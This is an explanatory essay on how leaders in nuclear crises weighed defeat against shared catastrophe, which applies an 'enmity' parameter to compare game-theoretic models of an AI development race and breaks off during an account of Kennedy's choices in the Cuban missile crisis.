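# How leaders have weighed national defeat against shared catastrophe in nuclear crises

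## What would show that a leader thinks defeat is worse than shared catastrophe?

Since the 1950s, the leaders of a few states have been able to start a war that would ruin their own country as well as the enemy's. Several of them have faced crises in which such a war looked possible and the surest way to avoid it was to let a rival win something. In the best-known case, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. In the war scare of 1983, some Soviet officials feared that an American surprise attack was coming. What leaders said and did in such crises is the main evidence of how they rank losing to an enemy against ruin for both sides.

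Researchers have since used that ranking to model a race to build advanced AI, in which rivals cut corners on safety to get there first. They have to assume how bad losing is, and the danger they predict depends on that assumption. The scale used here comes from one such model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), and it applies equally well to a nuclear crisis.

### The scale and the decision rule

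Victory is worth 1 to a leader, and shared catastrophe is worth 0. Shared catastrophe is any outcome that ruins both sides, such as a general nuclear war or, at the extreme, human extinction. Defeat is worth 1 − e, where e is the leader's "enmity". At e = 0, the leader does not care who wins. At e = 0.3, defeat is worth 0.7, so the leader would be indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a 70% chance of victory and a 30% chance of catastrophe. At e = 1, defeat is exactly as bad as catastrophe. Above 1, defeat is worse, and a leader who had to choose between certain defeat and certain catastrophe would choose catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues mention this last case but don't analyze it, and it is the one to look for in the history of nuclear crises.

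Now give the leader two options. Standing firm brings catastrophe with probability p, defeat with probability q, and victory otherwise. Its expected worth is

(1 − p − q) × 1 + q × (1 − e) + p × 0 = 1 − p − qe.

Conceding brings defeat, but it may not remove the danger altogether. If a chance r of catastrophe remains, conceding is worth (1 − r)(1 − e). The leader does better by standing firm when the first quantity exceeds the second, which (as long as q and r add up to less than 1) works out as

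e > (p − r) / (1 − q − r).

All three probabilities are the leader's own estimates at the time. A historian who later calculates that the real chance of war was one in three learns nothing about the leader from that figure unless the leader believed it too.

In the simplest case, q and r are both zero, so standing firm either works or ends in catastrophe, and conceding is completely safe. The rule then becomes e > p. A leader who knowingly accepts a 0.3 chance of nuclear war must therefore have an e above 0.3, but we can't tell from the choice how far above. It could be 0.35, which would mean the leader thinks defeat is about two-thirds as good as victory, or it could be 5. Here e is the leader's threshold risk, the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept to avoid that defeat.

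Standing firm might also end in defeat. If q = 0.5, the chance of victory falls to one in five, and only a leader with e above 0.6 would accept the same 0.3 chance of catastrophe. If instead q is zero but the leader expects a one-in-five chance of catastrophe even after conceding (r = 0.2), the rule gives 0.1 divided by 0.8, or 0.125. This leader may hardly mind losing, and stands firm because conceding would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only a third. An observer who assumed that conceding was safe would put the lower limit on e at 0.3, more than double its true value. If r rises above p, standing firm is the safer course, and even a leader with no stake in who wins would choose it. An observer could therefore mistake a leader's belief that catastrophe may come anyway for a preference for it.

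Ellsberg's RAND Corporation paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) describes the most dangerous version, in which a leader must either wait or launch an all-out nuclear strike. Suppose peace is worth 1 to the leader, suffering the first blow is worth 0, and striking first is worth 0.3. Waiting is then worth 1 minus the chance that the enemy attacks, so the leader strikes once that chance passes 0.7, a threshold Ellsberg called the "critical risk". If the enemy's bombers and missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, striking first might be worth 0.8. The critical risk then drops to 0.2, low enough for an ambiguous radar warning to matter. A leader who prefers peace to every other outcome may therefore start a nuclear war through pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent.

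A choice can reveal an e above 1 only if the leader sees no chance of victory, because the right-hand side of the rule reaches 1 only when p and q add up to 1. A leader who has given up hope of winning and could still accept defeat, but takes the course more likely to end in catastrophe, has shown that they consider defeat worse. With even a small hope of victory left, a leader whose e is just under 1 would make the same choice. A leader who concedes because it looks safer, while still seeing some chance of winning, has an e below 1 for that particular loss. One such concession can therefore rule out a preference for catastrophe over defeat, while a long career of frightening risks may never establish it.

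The rule treats leaders as if they weighed outcomes by their probabilities, but few have done so explicitly. Ellsberg allowed for impulsive or badly coordinated behaviour, and for subordinates acting without authority, in which case we can learn nothing about the leader from the "choice". He thought of his framework as "a machine for asking useful questions", and that description fits this rule too.

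### Which defeat?

A value of e always applies to a particular loss. The smallest loss is a position, such as a missile base or a foothold in a contested city. Next is a war, which a country can lose and carry on much as before. A greater loss is the regime, where the leader and the ruling party lose power and possibly their lives. The greatest is the nation's independence. The same person might have an e of 0.05 for the base and 0.9 for foreign conquest without being inconsistent. So if a leader gave up a base to avoid nuclear war, we can infer almost nothing about what they would do if enemy tanks were in the capital.

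The rungs are less separate in practice than on paper. Ellsberg listed things that could make peace look worse to Moscow and so weaken deterrence, such as losses in a limited war, shrinking prestige or alliances, and uprisings at home. Each is minor compared with a nuclear war, but a leader may see any of them as the first step towards losing everything, and will then defend a low rung as if it were the top one. A nation can also survive the fall of a government that its rulers would not survive, so a dictator's e for a lost war may be much higher than that of the people who would die in a nuclear one.

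While Cuba still resented the Soviet decision to remove the missiles without consulting it, Herbert Marchant, the British ambassador in Havana, wrote in a cable, "Better to be humiliated than to be wiped out." The cable appears in *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), from the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified records. Most people would agree with Marchant, but he was comparing annihilation with a mild form of defeat, and he was speaking for a country that wasn't his own.

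### What officials told leaders a nuclear war would do

Placing catastrophe at 0 assumes that the leader understood what a general nuclear war would be like and believed it would ruin both sides. American presidents had detailed estimates. Each year the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and very secret body under the National Security Council, analyzed a hypothetical Soviet–American war and estimated how many people would die. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reproduces summaries of its work for Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy.

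| Study | Imagined war | American deaths | Deaths on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Soviet attack in 1961 | 50 million of 179 million | 196 million of 952 million in the Soviet bloc and China, within 30 days |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962 | 60 million within a year | 96 million in the Soviet Union |
| 1961 | Soviet attack in autumn 1963 | 48 to 71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China, within a month |

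Estimates of American deaths had risen fast. In 1954 a forerunner of the subcommittee estimated at most 9.6 million deaths in American industrial areas; by 1957 the estimate for the whole country was 46 to 85 million. In June 1961, with a crisis over Berlin building, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated how many people the full American war plan would kill on the other side. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives the toll as about half the Soviet population, 104 million people in China, and 2.6 million in Poland, where the targets were air defences.

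These forecasts are horrifying, but they fall short of extinction. In the 1958 study, more than two-thirds of Americans were still alive, and the subcommittee judged that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States." A secret targeting study the following year examined how the country could "prevail", by which officials meant that it would survive as a nation while its enemies lost the will and the ability to fight. An official who believed in 1958 that the United States would end up stronger saw general war as closer to a monstrous kind of victory than to a zero for both sides on the scale, so a willingness to risk it tells us less about how much that official feared defeat. Eisenhower was uneasy with these calculations and told his advisers that there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure.

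In 1963 the subcommittee found that neither country could come out of a full exchange without very severe damage and high casualties, even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate". Strategists came to call this condition mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack, so neither can win by striking first. The weapons make the catastrophe a shared one, but a leader may still consider defeat better or worse than that catastrophe. General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, told Kennedy's council that nuclear war was now impossible if rational men controlled governments. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was less sure. He argued that if both sides felt certain that nobody would use the weapons, one of them would be tempted to push the other past what it could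 tolerate.

The main exception to "not extinction" comes from Moscow, where in March 1954 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and three other senior physicists drafted an article warning of "an enormous threat of the termination of all life on Earth". They wrote that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible over the whole globe. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe the episode in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). A minister sent the draft to Nikita Khrushchev, the party's first secretary, with copies to Georgii Malenkov, the head of government, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. Malenkov had already said in a speech on 12 March that a war with modern weapons would end world civilisation, and Smirnov and Zubok suspect that he knew the physicists' views beforehand. After his rivals attacked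 him for the remark, he took it back and assured the public that Soviet weapons would crush any aggressor. Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if all must perish. Khrushchev called the remark "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful" and pushed Malenkov out, but soon showed that he held much the same view of nuclear war.

A few scientists had told the leadership that they feared extinction, but no government had forecast it. At the 1955 Geneva summit, Eisenhower told the Soviet defence minister, Georgi Zhukov, that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs went off in one month. Both men were thinking mainly of radioactive dust.

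Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev can have had nuclear winter, the best-known route from nuclear war to worldwide famine, in mind during the Cuban crisis. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) dates the major studies that raised this alarm to the 1980s, two decades later. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities would send smoke into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out, and the smoke would block sunlight for years. The size of the effect is still disputed, as Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, and another team's finding that much less soot would rise and spread. The review concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.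 Hardly any leader in a real crisis, then, has had to weigh defeat against a disaster they firmly expected to leave no survivors.

### Words and choices

The Malenkov affair shows that what a leader says about which outcome is worse can be poor evidence of what he believes. Khrushchev sounded unafraid of nuclear war when he denounced Malenkov, but the denunciation was also a good way to ruin a competitor, and Smirnov and Zubok cannot tell how far he meant it.

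Foreign audiences give leaders a stronger incentive in the same direction. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be a disaster for the person making it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) described ways around this problem. The threatener can make a binding commitment, stake something valuable on carrying out the threat, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational himself. A leader who wants to be believed therefore has a reason to claim an e above 1, whether or not it is true. Private remarks to people who gain nothing from the bluff deserve more weight, as do admissions of fear that harm the speaker.

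A leader's revealed preferences are the ones their choices imply, and choices are harder to fake than words. But we can use the decision rule to infer a limit on e from a choice only if we already know what the leader believed about p, q and r. Any surviving evidence of those beliefs is in the same documents as the boasts. Neither words nor choices directly show what the leader would have done had catastrophe been certain, so we have to infer it.

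### How each kind of evidence misleads

The best evidence is a recording of leaders talking while the outcome was still uncertain. Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings, including those of ExComm, the group of advisers he convened during the missile crisis. But the tapes are incomplete. Reels start and stop mid-meeting, and one in the Miller Center's *Secret White House Tapes* holds only part of the September 1963 discussion in which Kennedy spoke of a stalemate. The transcript in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* is missing words where an adviser judges the tone of a letter from Khrushchev. Kennedy also knew he was being recorded, unlike most people in the room.

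The next kind of evidence is minutes, which are usually written promptly, but somebody has decided what to leave out. In July 1961 Kennedy heard his first briefing from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, and the fullest account to surface is a short memorandum that a military aide wrote for Vice President Johnson. The American Prospect printed it in 1994 with an article that interpreted the exercise as a real plan to strike the Soviet Union first. The National Security Archive rejects that reading. It says the subcommittee analysed hypothetical wars while other offices drew up the real plans, and that the 1961 study covered the usual scenario of a Soviet surprise attack and American retaliation.

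Even accurate minutes can record a lie. On 30 October 1962 Khrushchev told Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak party leader, that he had dropped his demand for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The National Security Archive points out that he had in fact secretly won this concession. The same minutes contain some of his plainest words about the horror of nuclear war, and readers have to decide how far to believe them.

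Letters give a leader's own words on a known date, but people write them to influence the recipient. When Khrushchev wrote to Fidel Castro in January 1963 that he had withdrawn the missiles to save Cuba from invasion, he was trying to soothe an angry ally whose friendship he needed. Diaries have no such recipient, so they are good evidence of mood and private doubt, but the diarist hears only one side of events and may already be thinking of posterity.

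Interviews given decades later rank well below all of these. In January 1992 Castro spent hours recounting what he had felt thirty years earlier, but by then he had long known about the Turkish missiles and resented the bargain over them. William Burr, writing in the Wilson Center bulletin, calls oral history "only a stopgap", though he accepts that it may be essential where no written record exists.

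Memoirs are the weakest evidence. In the same bulletin, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, lists their usual faults as vague dates, selective recall and an inflated role for the author. Soviet memoirs were also censored. One volume of recollections about Kurchatov, published in 1988, never mentions Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the bomb project. American memoirs have milder versions of the problem. Kennedy's most quoted reaction to the casualty figures, "And we call ourselves the human race," comes from a book Rusk published in 1990, and the National Security Archive says only that Kennedy "may" have made the remark after the July 1961 briefing.

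This order is only rough, because early sources can be poorly informed. About two weeks after the missile crisis, a Pentagon study of its lessons, written without knowledge of the secret bargain over Turkey, concluded that the threat of force alone had made the Soviets back down. Castro's recollections, though late and resentful, are the better guide on that point. Historians also have hours of recordings of Kennedy's deliberations but nothing comparable for Khrushchev, so any estimate of what Khrushchev feared most is less certain.

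## What do models of an AI race assume about losing?

Game-theoretic models of an AI race make different assumptions about how bad it is to come second. Of the seven compared below, four let defeat be anything from harmless to as bad as catastrophe, two treat defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, and one doesn't rank them directly. None analyzes what happens when rivals would rather see everyone ruined than lose. Even within the range from harmless to as bad as catastrophe, the choice of assumption can change the predicted chance of disaster from zero to three in four.

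### The original model, step by step

Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.4 and picks a safety level of 0.9, while its rival has a capability of 0.2 and picks 0.6. Their scores are −0.5 and −0.4, so the less capable and less careful team wins, and both teams face a 40% chance of disaster.

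Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, differences in capability matter little compared with what a team can gain by taking fewer precautions. For example, at μ = 0.5, a team with the highest possible capability that took full precautions would lose to a team with the lowest capability if the weaker team set its safety level below 0.5.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is between 0 and 1. They leave out values of e above 1, which would describe teams that "hate each other so much" that they prefer disaster to a rival's success.

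In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard the problem was. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Start with every team at the same safety level s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. One team now lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, since its AI succeeds with probability s, and losing is worth s(1 − e), since the rival that wins has the same safety level. The difference is se, so the team gains εse/μ. Against that, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and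 the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, no team gains by skimping on safety, so every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams and μ = 0.5, an enmity (e) of 1 leads both teams to choose a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. That chance falls to 50% at e = 0.5 and to zero at e = 0.25. The three races differ only in how the teams feel about losing. More competitors make a given enmity more dangerous. With five teams, the risk at e = 0.25 is 60%, and the race is safe only if e is 0.1 or less.

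However, the zero depends on the teams not knowing their own or each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams and μ = 0.5, their formulas give the first three rows below. The last row extends the same reasoning to an enmity of 2, which is beyond the range they consider.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all teams know everyone's |
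|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 88% | 89% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, which explains the high figures in the middle column. In the right-hand column, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leading team has safety level s and is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives the second team a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The second team therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can keep its lead only with a safety level of about Δ/e or less.

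The risk in the right-hand column stops rising above e = 1. Even a rival that abandons every precaution cannot overtake a leader whose safety level is no higher than its lead, so extra hatred has no effect. In the other two columns the risk keeps rising, but slowly. The difference between e = 0.25 and e = 1 therefore matters much more in these examples than the difference between 1 and 2. A historical record that only ruled out values above 1 would leave most of the uncertainty about an AI race in place.

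Two later papers keep these payoffs and change other parts of the game. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck, so the team with the higher score usually, but not always, wins. The more luck matters, the less a team gains by neglecting safety, and the risk generally falls. Greater enmity still makes the race more dangerous, especially when a small lead almost guarantees a win. The paper also considers races in which the losers' unsafe systems can cause harm too, which gives each side less reason to take precautions of its own.

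Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that the disaster could be milder than extinction, such as severe damage to infrastructure from which society eventually recovers, provided that every firm loses whatever it hoped to gain. The value of e therefore depends on how severe the disaster is, because the same defeat looks worse when compared with a milder catastrophe. A leader might have an e of 0.9 when the alternative is a ruined economy and 0.2 when it is the end of humanity.

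Their main proposal is for rivals to lower their enmity by agreeing, before the race, that the winner will donate a share of its profits to good causes. If two firms with an enmity of 1 each value a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar they keep, pledging half the prize lowers their effective enmity to 0.625, because the loser now gets something it values. In the two-team race with unknown capabilities, this cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 60%, and a pledge of five-sixths eliminates it. How bad a defeat is depends partly on what the winner is expected to do afterwards, which a credible promise can change.

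### When catastrophe costs more than defeat

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically important tasks. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage and lies between 0 and 1, while C has no upper limit. They present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, because it allows catastrophe to be much worse than defeat.

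It is less of a departure than it looks. If we rescale their payoffs so that catastrophe is worth 0 and victory 1, W and C combine into a single number:

e = W / (1 + C).

With W = 1, a C of 1 gives an enmity, e, of 0.5, and a C of 3 gives 0.25. The older model already allowed for both. Since W cannot exceed 1 and C, as a cost, cannot be negative, e cannot exceed 1. The older model's thresholds for when a state should race depend on W and C only through this ratio, so we can restate them all in terms of e.

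The important change is that states have only two options. Racing carries a fixed 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, while pausing carries none. A state that races against a paused rival improves its chance of winning. This produces four situations:

- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
- In "Trust", each state will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't.
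- In "Subversion", the state in front pauses and the one behind races to catch up.
- In "Preemption", both race. The name refers to getting ahead of a rival, with no military attack involved.

In the version of the model where small leads matter most, two equally capable states both race if e is above about 0.39. Between 0.10 and 0.39, they are in the Trust situation. Below 0.10, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty raises the threshold for racing from 0.39 to 0.57, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning.

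Subversion occurs only when the race is unequal. If the leading state would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, subversion occurs for values of e between about 0.22 and 0.43. The leader has little reason to accept extra danger because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard has little hope of winning unless it accepts that danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

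These thresholds are far below 1, so two evenly matched governments could regard losing as less than half as bad as catastrophe and still race, even though both know the race might destroy them.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite expert warnings, the 28 countries that signed a declaration at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This is evidence about C, but e also depends on W, and the evidence doesn't show how a government compares the two. A government can become more afraid of AI and more afraid of China at the same time, and if both fears grew in the right proportion, e would not change.

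### When defeat counts as catastrophe

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the opposite approach. They adopt the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, to show that those assumptions count against racing. They assume first that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage decisive enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed state, and second that states care above all about survival. A state at an adversary's "total mercy" is then in the worst possible position, as is a state whose people are extinct, so e is 1 on the scale used here.

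In one example, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The example assumes that these two outcomes are equally bad, so the United States goes ahead because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance.

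In this example, the United States can choose to build even if it thinks Chinese dominance is less bad than extinction. Suppose China would also run a 10% risk of losing control, and the United States values a world without superintelligence as much as victory. Building is then worth 0.9, and holding back is worth 0.98 − 0.18e, where e is how bad Chinese dominance is relative to extinction. The United States builds if e is above about 0.44, so a government that thought Chinese dominance was half as bad as extinction would make the same choice as one that thought them equally bad.

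Katzke and Futerman argue that each state would prefer that neither builds superintelligence, because racing could also cause a war or destroy democracy at home. Each would build it only if it expected the other to, so they don't conclude that a race is inevitable. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (This reading requires the first number in each cell of the printed table to belong to the player choosing the column. If it belonged to the player choosing the row, as is usual, restraint would be the best choice whatever the other side did.) Treating defeat as the worst outcome therefore doesn't by itself commit a state to racing, and it also gives the state a strong reason to want an agreement that would stop its rival.

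*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a paper on how to enforce such an agreement, makes the same assumption for convenience. It discusses AI chips with a built-in security processor that lets other countries check what the chips are doing. It values keeping an agreement at 1, and both losing a race and suffering a catastrophe at 0. In its main example, winning a race is worth 1.5 and racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. A state would then break the agreement only if it expected that, assuming no catastrophe, it had at least a 74% chance of winning the race.

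Aarne and Petrie say that treating defeat as equal to destruction by AI is "likely not realistic" and that states "would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs." They add that correcting this assumption could make cheating more tempting. If defeat were worth 0.5 in their example, the chance of winning needed to make cheating worthwhile would drop from 74% to about 61%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a milder defeat makes everyone more careful.

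The two results are compatible because a different choice risks defeat in each model. Armstrong's teams are already in a race, and taking precautions makes them more likely to lose it. Aarne and Petrie's states are at peace, and a state that cheats starts a race it might lose. Fear of defeat may therefore make a leader reckless in the first case and cautious in the second. Similarly, a leader in a nuclear crisis can take the fear of losing as a reason to stand firm or to avoid starting the confrontation.

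### The assumptions side by side

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries each choose a steady or an accelerated programme. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B, which is smaller but still above zero. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c. A country that stays steady while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The the model does not compare defeat directly with ruin.

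Accelerating against a steady rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, each prefers to stay steady as long as the other does. Each will still accelerate if it expects the other to, because the other's acceleration already imposes the full loss on both. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

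If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, the expected gain from accelerating is 1.8. If the shared harm c is 1, both countries accelerate and the winner ends up with 9, compared with 4 for losing a race in which nobody accelerated. Each country would therefore rather win and bear the shared harm than lose and avoid it, as is true whenever the model produces a prisoner's dilemma. A country that keeps nine-tenths of its prize has not been ruined, so this doesn't show a preference for catastrophe over defeat. Because c is a single number that stands for many different dangers, we can't infer from the payoffs how either country ranks defeat against ruin. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also includes a shared loss from catastrophe, which cancels out of the decision to race.

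| Model | Victory | Defeat | Catastrophe | Enmity on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | 1 − e | 0 | 0 to 1; higher values mentioned but not analysed |
| Bova and colleagues | 1 before any pledge | 1 − e before any pledge | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Emery and colleagues | 1 | 1 − e | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | 1 − W | −C | W/(1 + C), so 0 to 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | No number given | Worst case | Worst case | 1 |
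| Aarne and Petrie | 1.5 in the main example | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Abraham and colleagues | A | B, above zero | c subtracted from both sides' payoffs | No single value |

Models that allow a range of values often use the upper half in their illustrations. Armstrong and colleagues plot their graphs at 0.5 and 1, and Emery and colleagues show their main result at 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues chose their values to show how the model behaves and don't claim that any government or company holds them. A reader who remembers only these graphs could easily mistake the assumption that defeat is nearly as bad as disaster for a finding.

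### Does anyone rank defeat below extinction?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which they say "implied that losing to an adversary was seen as worse than risking nuclear war." They warn that officials in an AI race might reason the same way and accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where they argue against such a race.

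Taken literally, the slogan implies an e above 1. The explanation that follows it is a much weaker claim, because someone can consider defeat worse than a risk of nuclear war without considering it worse than nuclear war itself. An official needs an e of only slightly more than 0.1 to accept a 10% risk of losing control, if racing would otherwise ensure victory and holding back would mean certain defeat.

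The same gap appears in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which has a section headed "Actors May Risk Extinction Over Individual Defeat". In its example, military leaders can give weapons more autonomy and accept a 10% chance of human extinction, or refuse and face a 99% chance of losing a war. Let victory be worth 1, extinction 0, and defeat 1 − e, where e is how bad defeat is relative to extinction. If accepting the risk guarantees victory as long as humanity survives, accepting is worth 0.9 and refusing is worth 1 − 0.99e, so the leaders accept if e is above 0.101. The example is plausible because they would take the gamble even if they thought losing the war was only one-eighth as bad as extinction.

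Popular arguments for racing need to assume even less. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sums up the usual case before disputing it: if we don't build it, they will, and "if they build it, that would be worse." This compares a rival's AI with one's own, so any e above zero is enough to support the premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading advocate of an American lead, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. As Rendall and colleagues report, he also argued that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety. Someone who believes that can favour racing as less dangerous without a view on whether tyranny is worse than extinction.

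There is also a theoretical reason for stopping at 1. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who observed that no state can outlast humanity, so a threat to everyone is also a threat to every nation. A government that cares only about national survival therefore can't prefer extinction to conquest. To get above 1, it would have to care about something else. It might hate its rival enough to prefer extinction, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest, or believe that life under the victor would be worse.

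Katzke and Futerman's clearest example of a person ranking the two outcomes points the other way. During the Second World War, some American physicists feared that the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The quotation comes from a magazine article published in 1959, so it is a recollection. On Compton's view, conquest by Nazi Germany has an e close to zero, which Katzke and Futerman call an "extreme position". His colleagues eventually calculated that such a fire was very unlikely, although Emery and colleagues note that some of them kept worrying until after the test, which took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

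## What risks did Kennedy accept in October 1962, and what did he concede to avoid war?

President Kennedy took a course he thought could end in nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. On the twelfth day of the crisis, he secretly offered to give up American missiles in Turkey, and he may have been ready to do so publicly. His choices show that he would accept some risk of catastrophe to avoid a political defeat, but they indicate only rough limits on that risk.

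### The crisis in outline

On 15 October 1962, American analysts studying photographs from a U-2 spy plane found Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Some sites were for missiles that could reach New Orleans, and others were for missiles that could reach central Canada. Kennedy and ExComm, his group of advisers, debated in secret for a week. On 22 October he revealed the sites on television and announced a naval blockade of military shipments to Cuba, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war. The United States put its nuclear forces on the highest alert short of a full war footing and rushed about 100,000 troops to Florida. Soviet ships with suspect cargo stayed away from the blockade, but work on the sites continued.

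*The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) describes the last days of the crisis. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a rambling private letter hinting that he might remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day a public letter demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiters, fifteen ageing nuclear missiles stationed in Turkey under NATO. A Soviet missile then shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing the pilot. That evening Kennedy accepted the terms of the first letter, and his brother Robert, the attorney general, gave the Soviet ambassador a private assurance about the missiles in Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev, who feared that an American attack was close, announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

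Most people read Kennedy's secret recordings as transcripts, which are less reliable than they look. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) opens with a warning that all transcripts are "imperfect abstracts of spoken conversation". The standard early transcript for 27 October is *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987). McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who had been in the room, transcribed the tapes himself with "no claims to expert skill", and James Blight then shortened the transcript. The microphones recorded only what people said in the Cabinet Room. The transcript omits Robert Kennedy's meeting with the Soviet ambassador because the full committee never discussed it.

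### Air strike or blockade

The first plan was to attack. Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* reports that the earliest meeting that day ended with the Pentagon agreeing to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion. It also reports that Bundy for a time favoured taking no action because he was worried about Berlin. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the missiles did "not at all" change the strategic balance, but most of the group considered them politically unacceptable. Sherwin's *One Step from Nuclear War* (2012) says Kennedy leaned towards force at first but within 48 hours was privately telling his brother to steer the group towards a blockade. Sherwin gives some of the credit to Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, who had urged Kennedy in writing to make clear that missile bases anywhere were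 negotiable "before we start anything". Sherwin admits that the evidence for Stevenson's influence is circumstantial.

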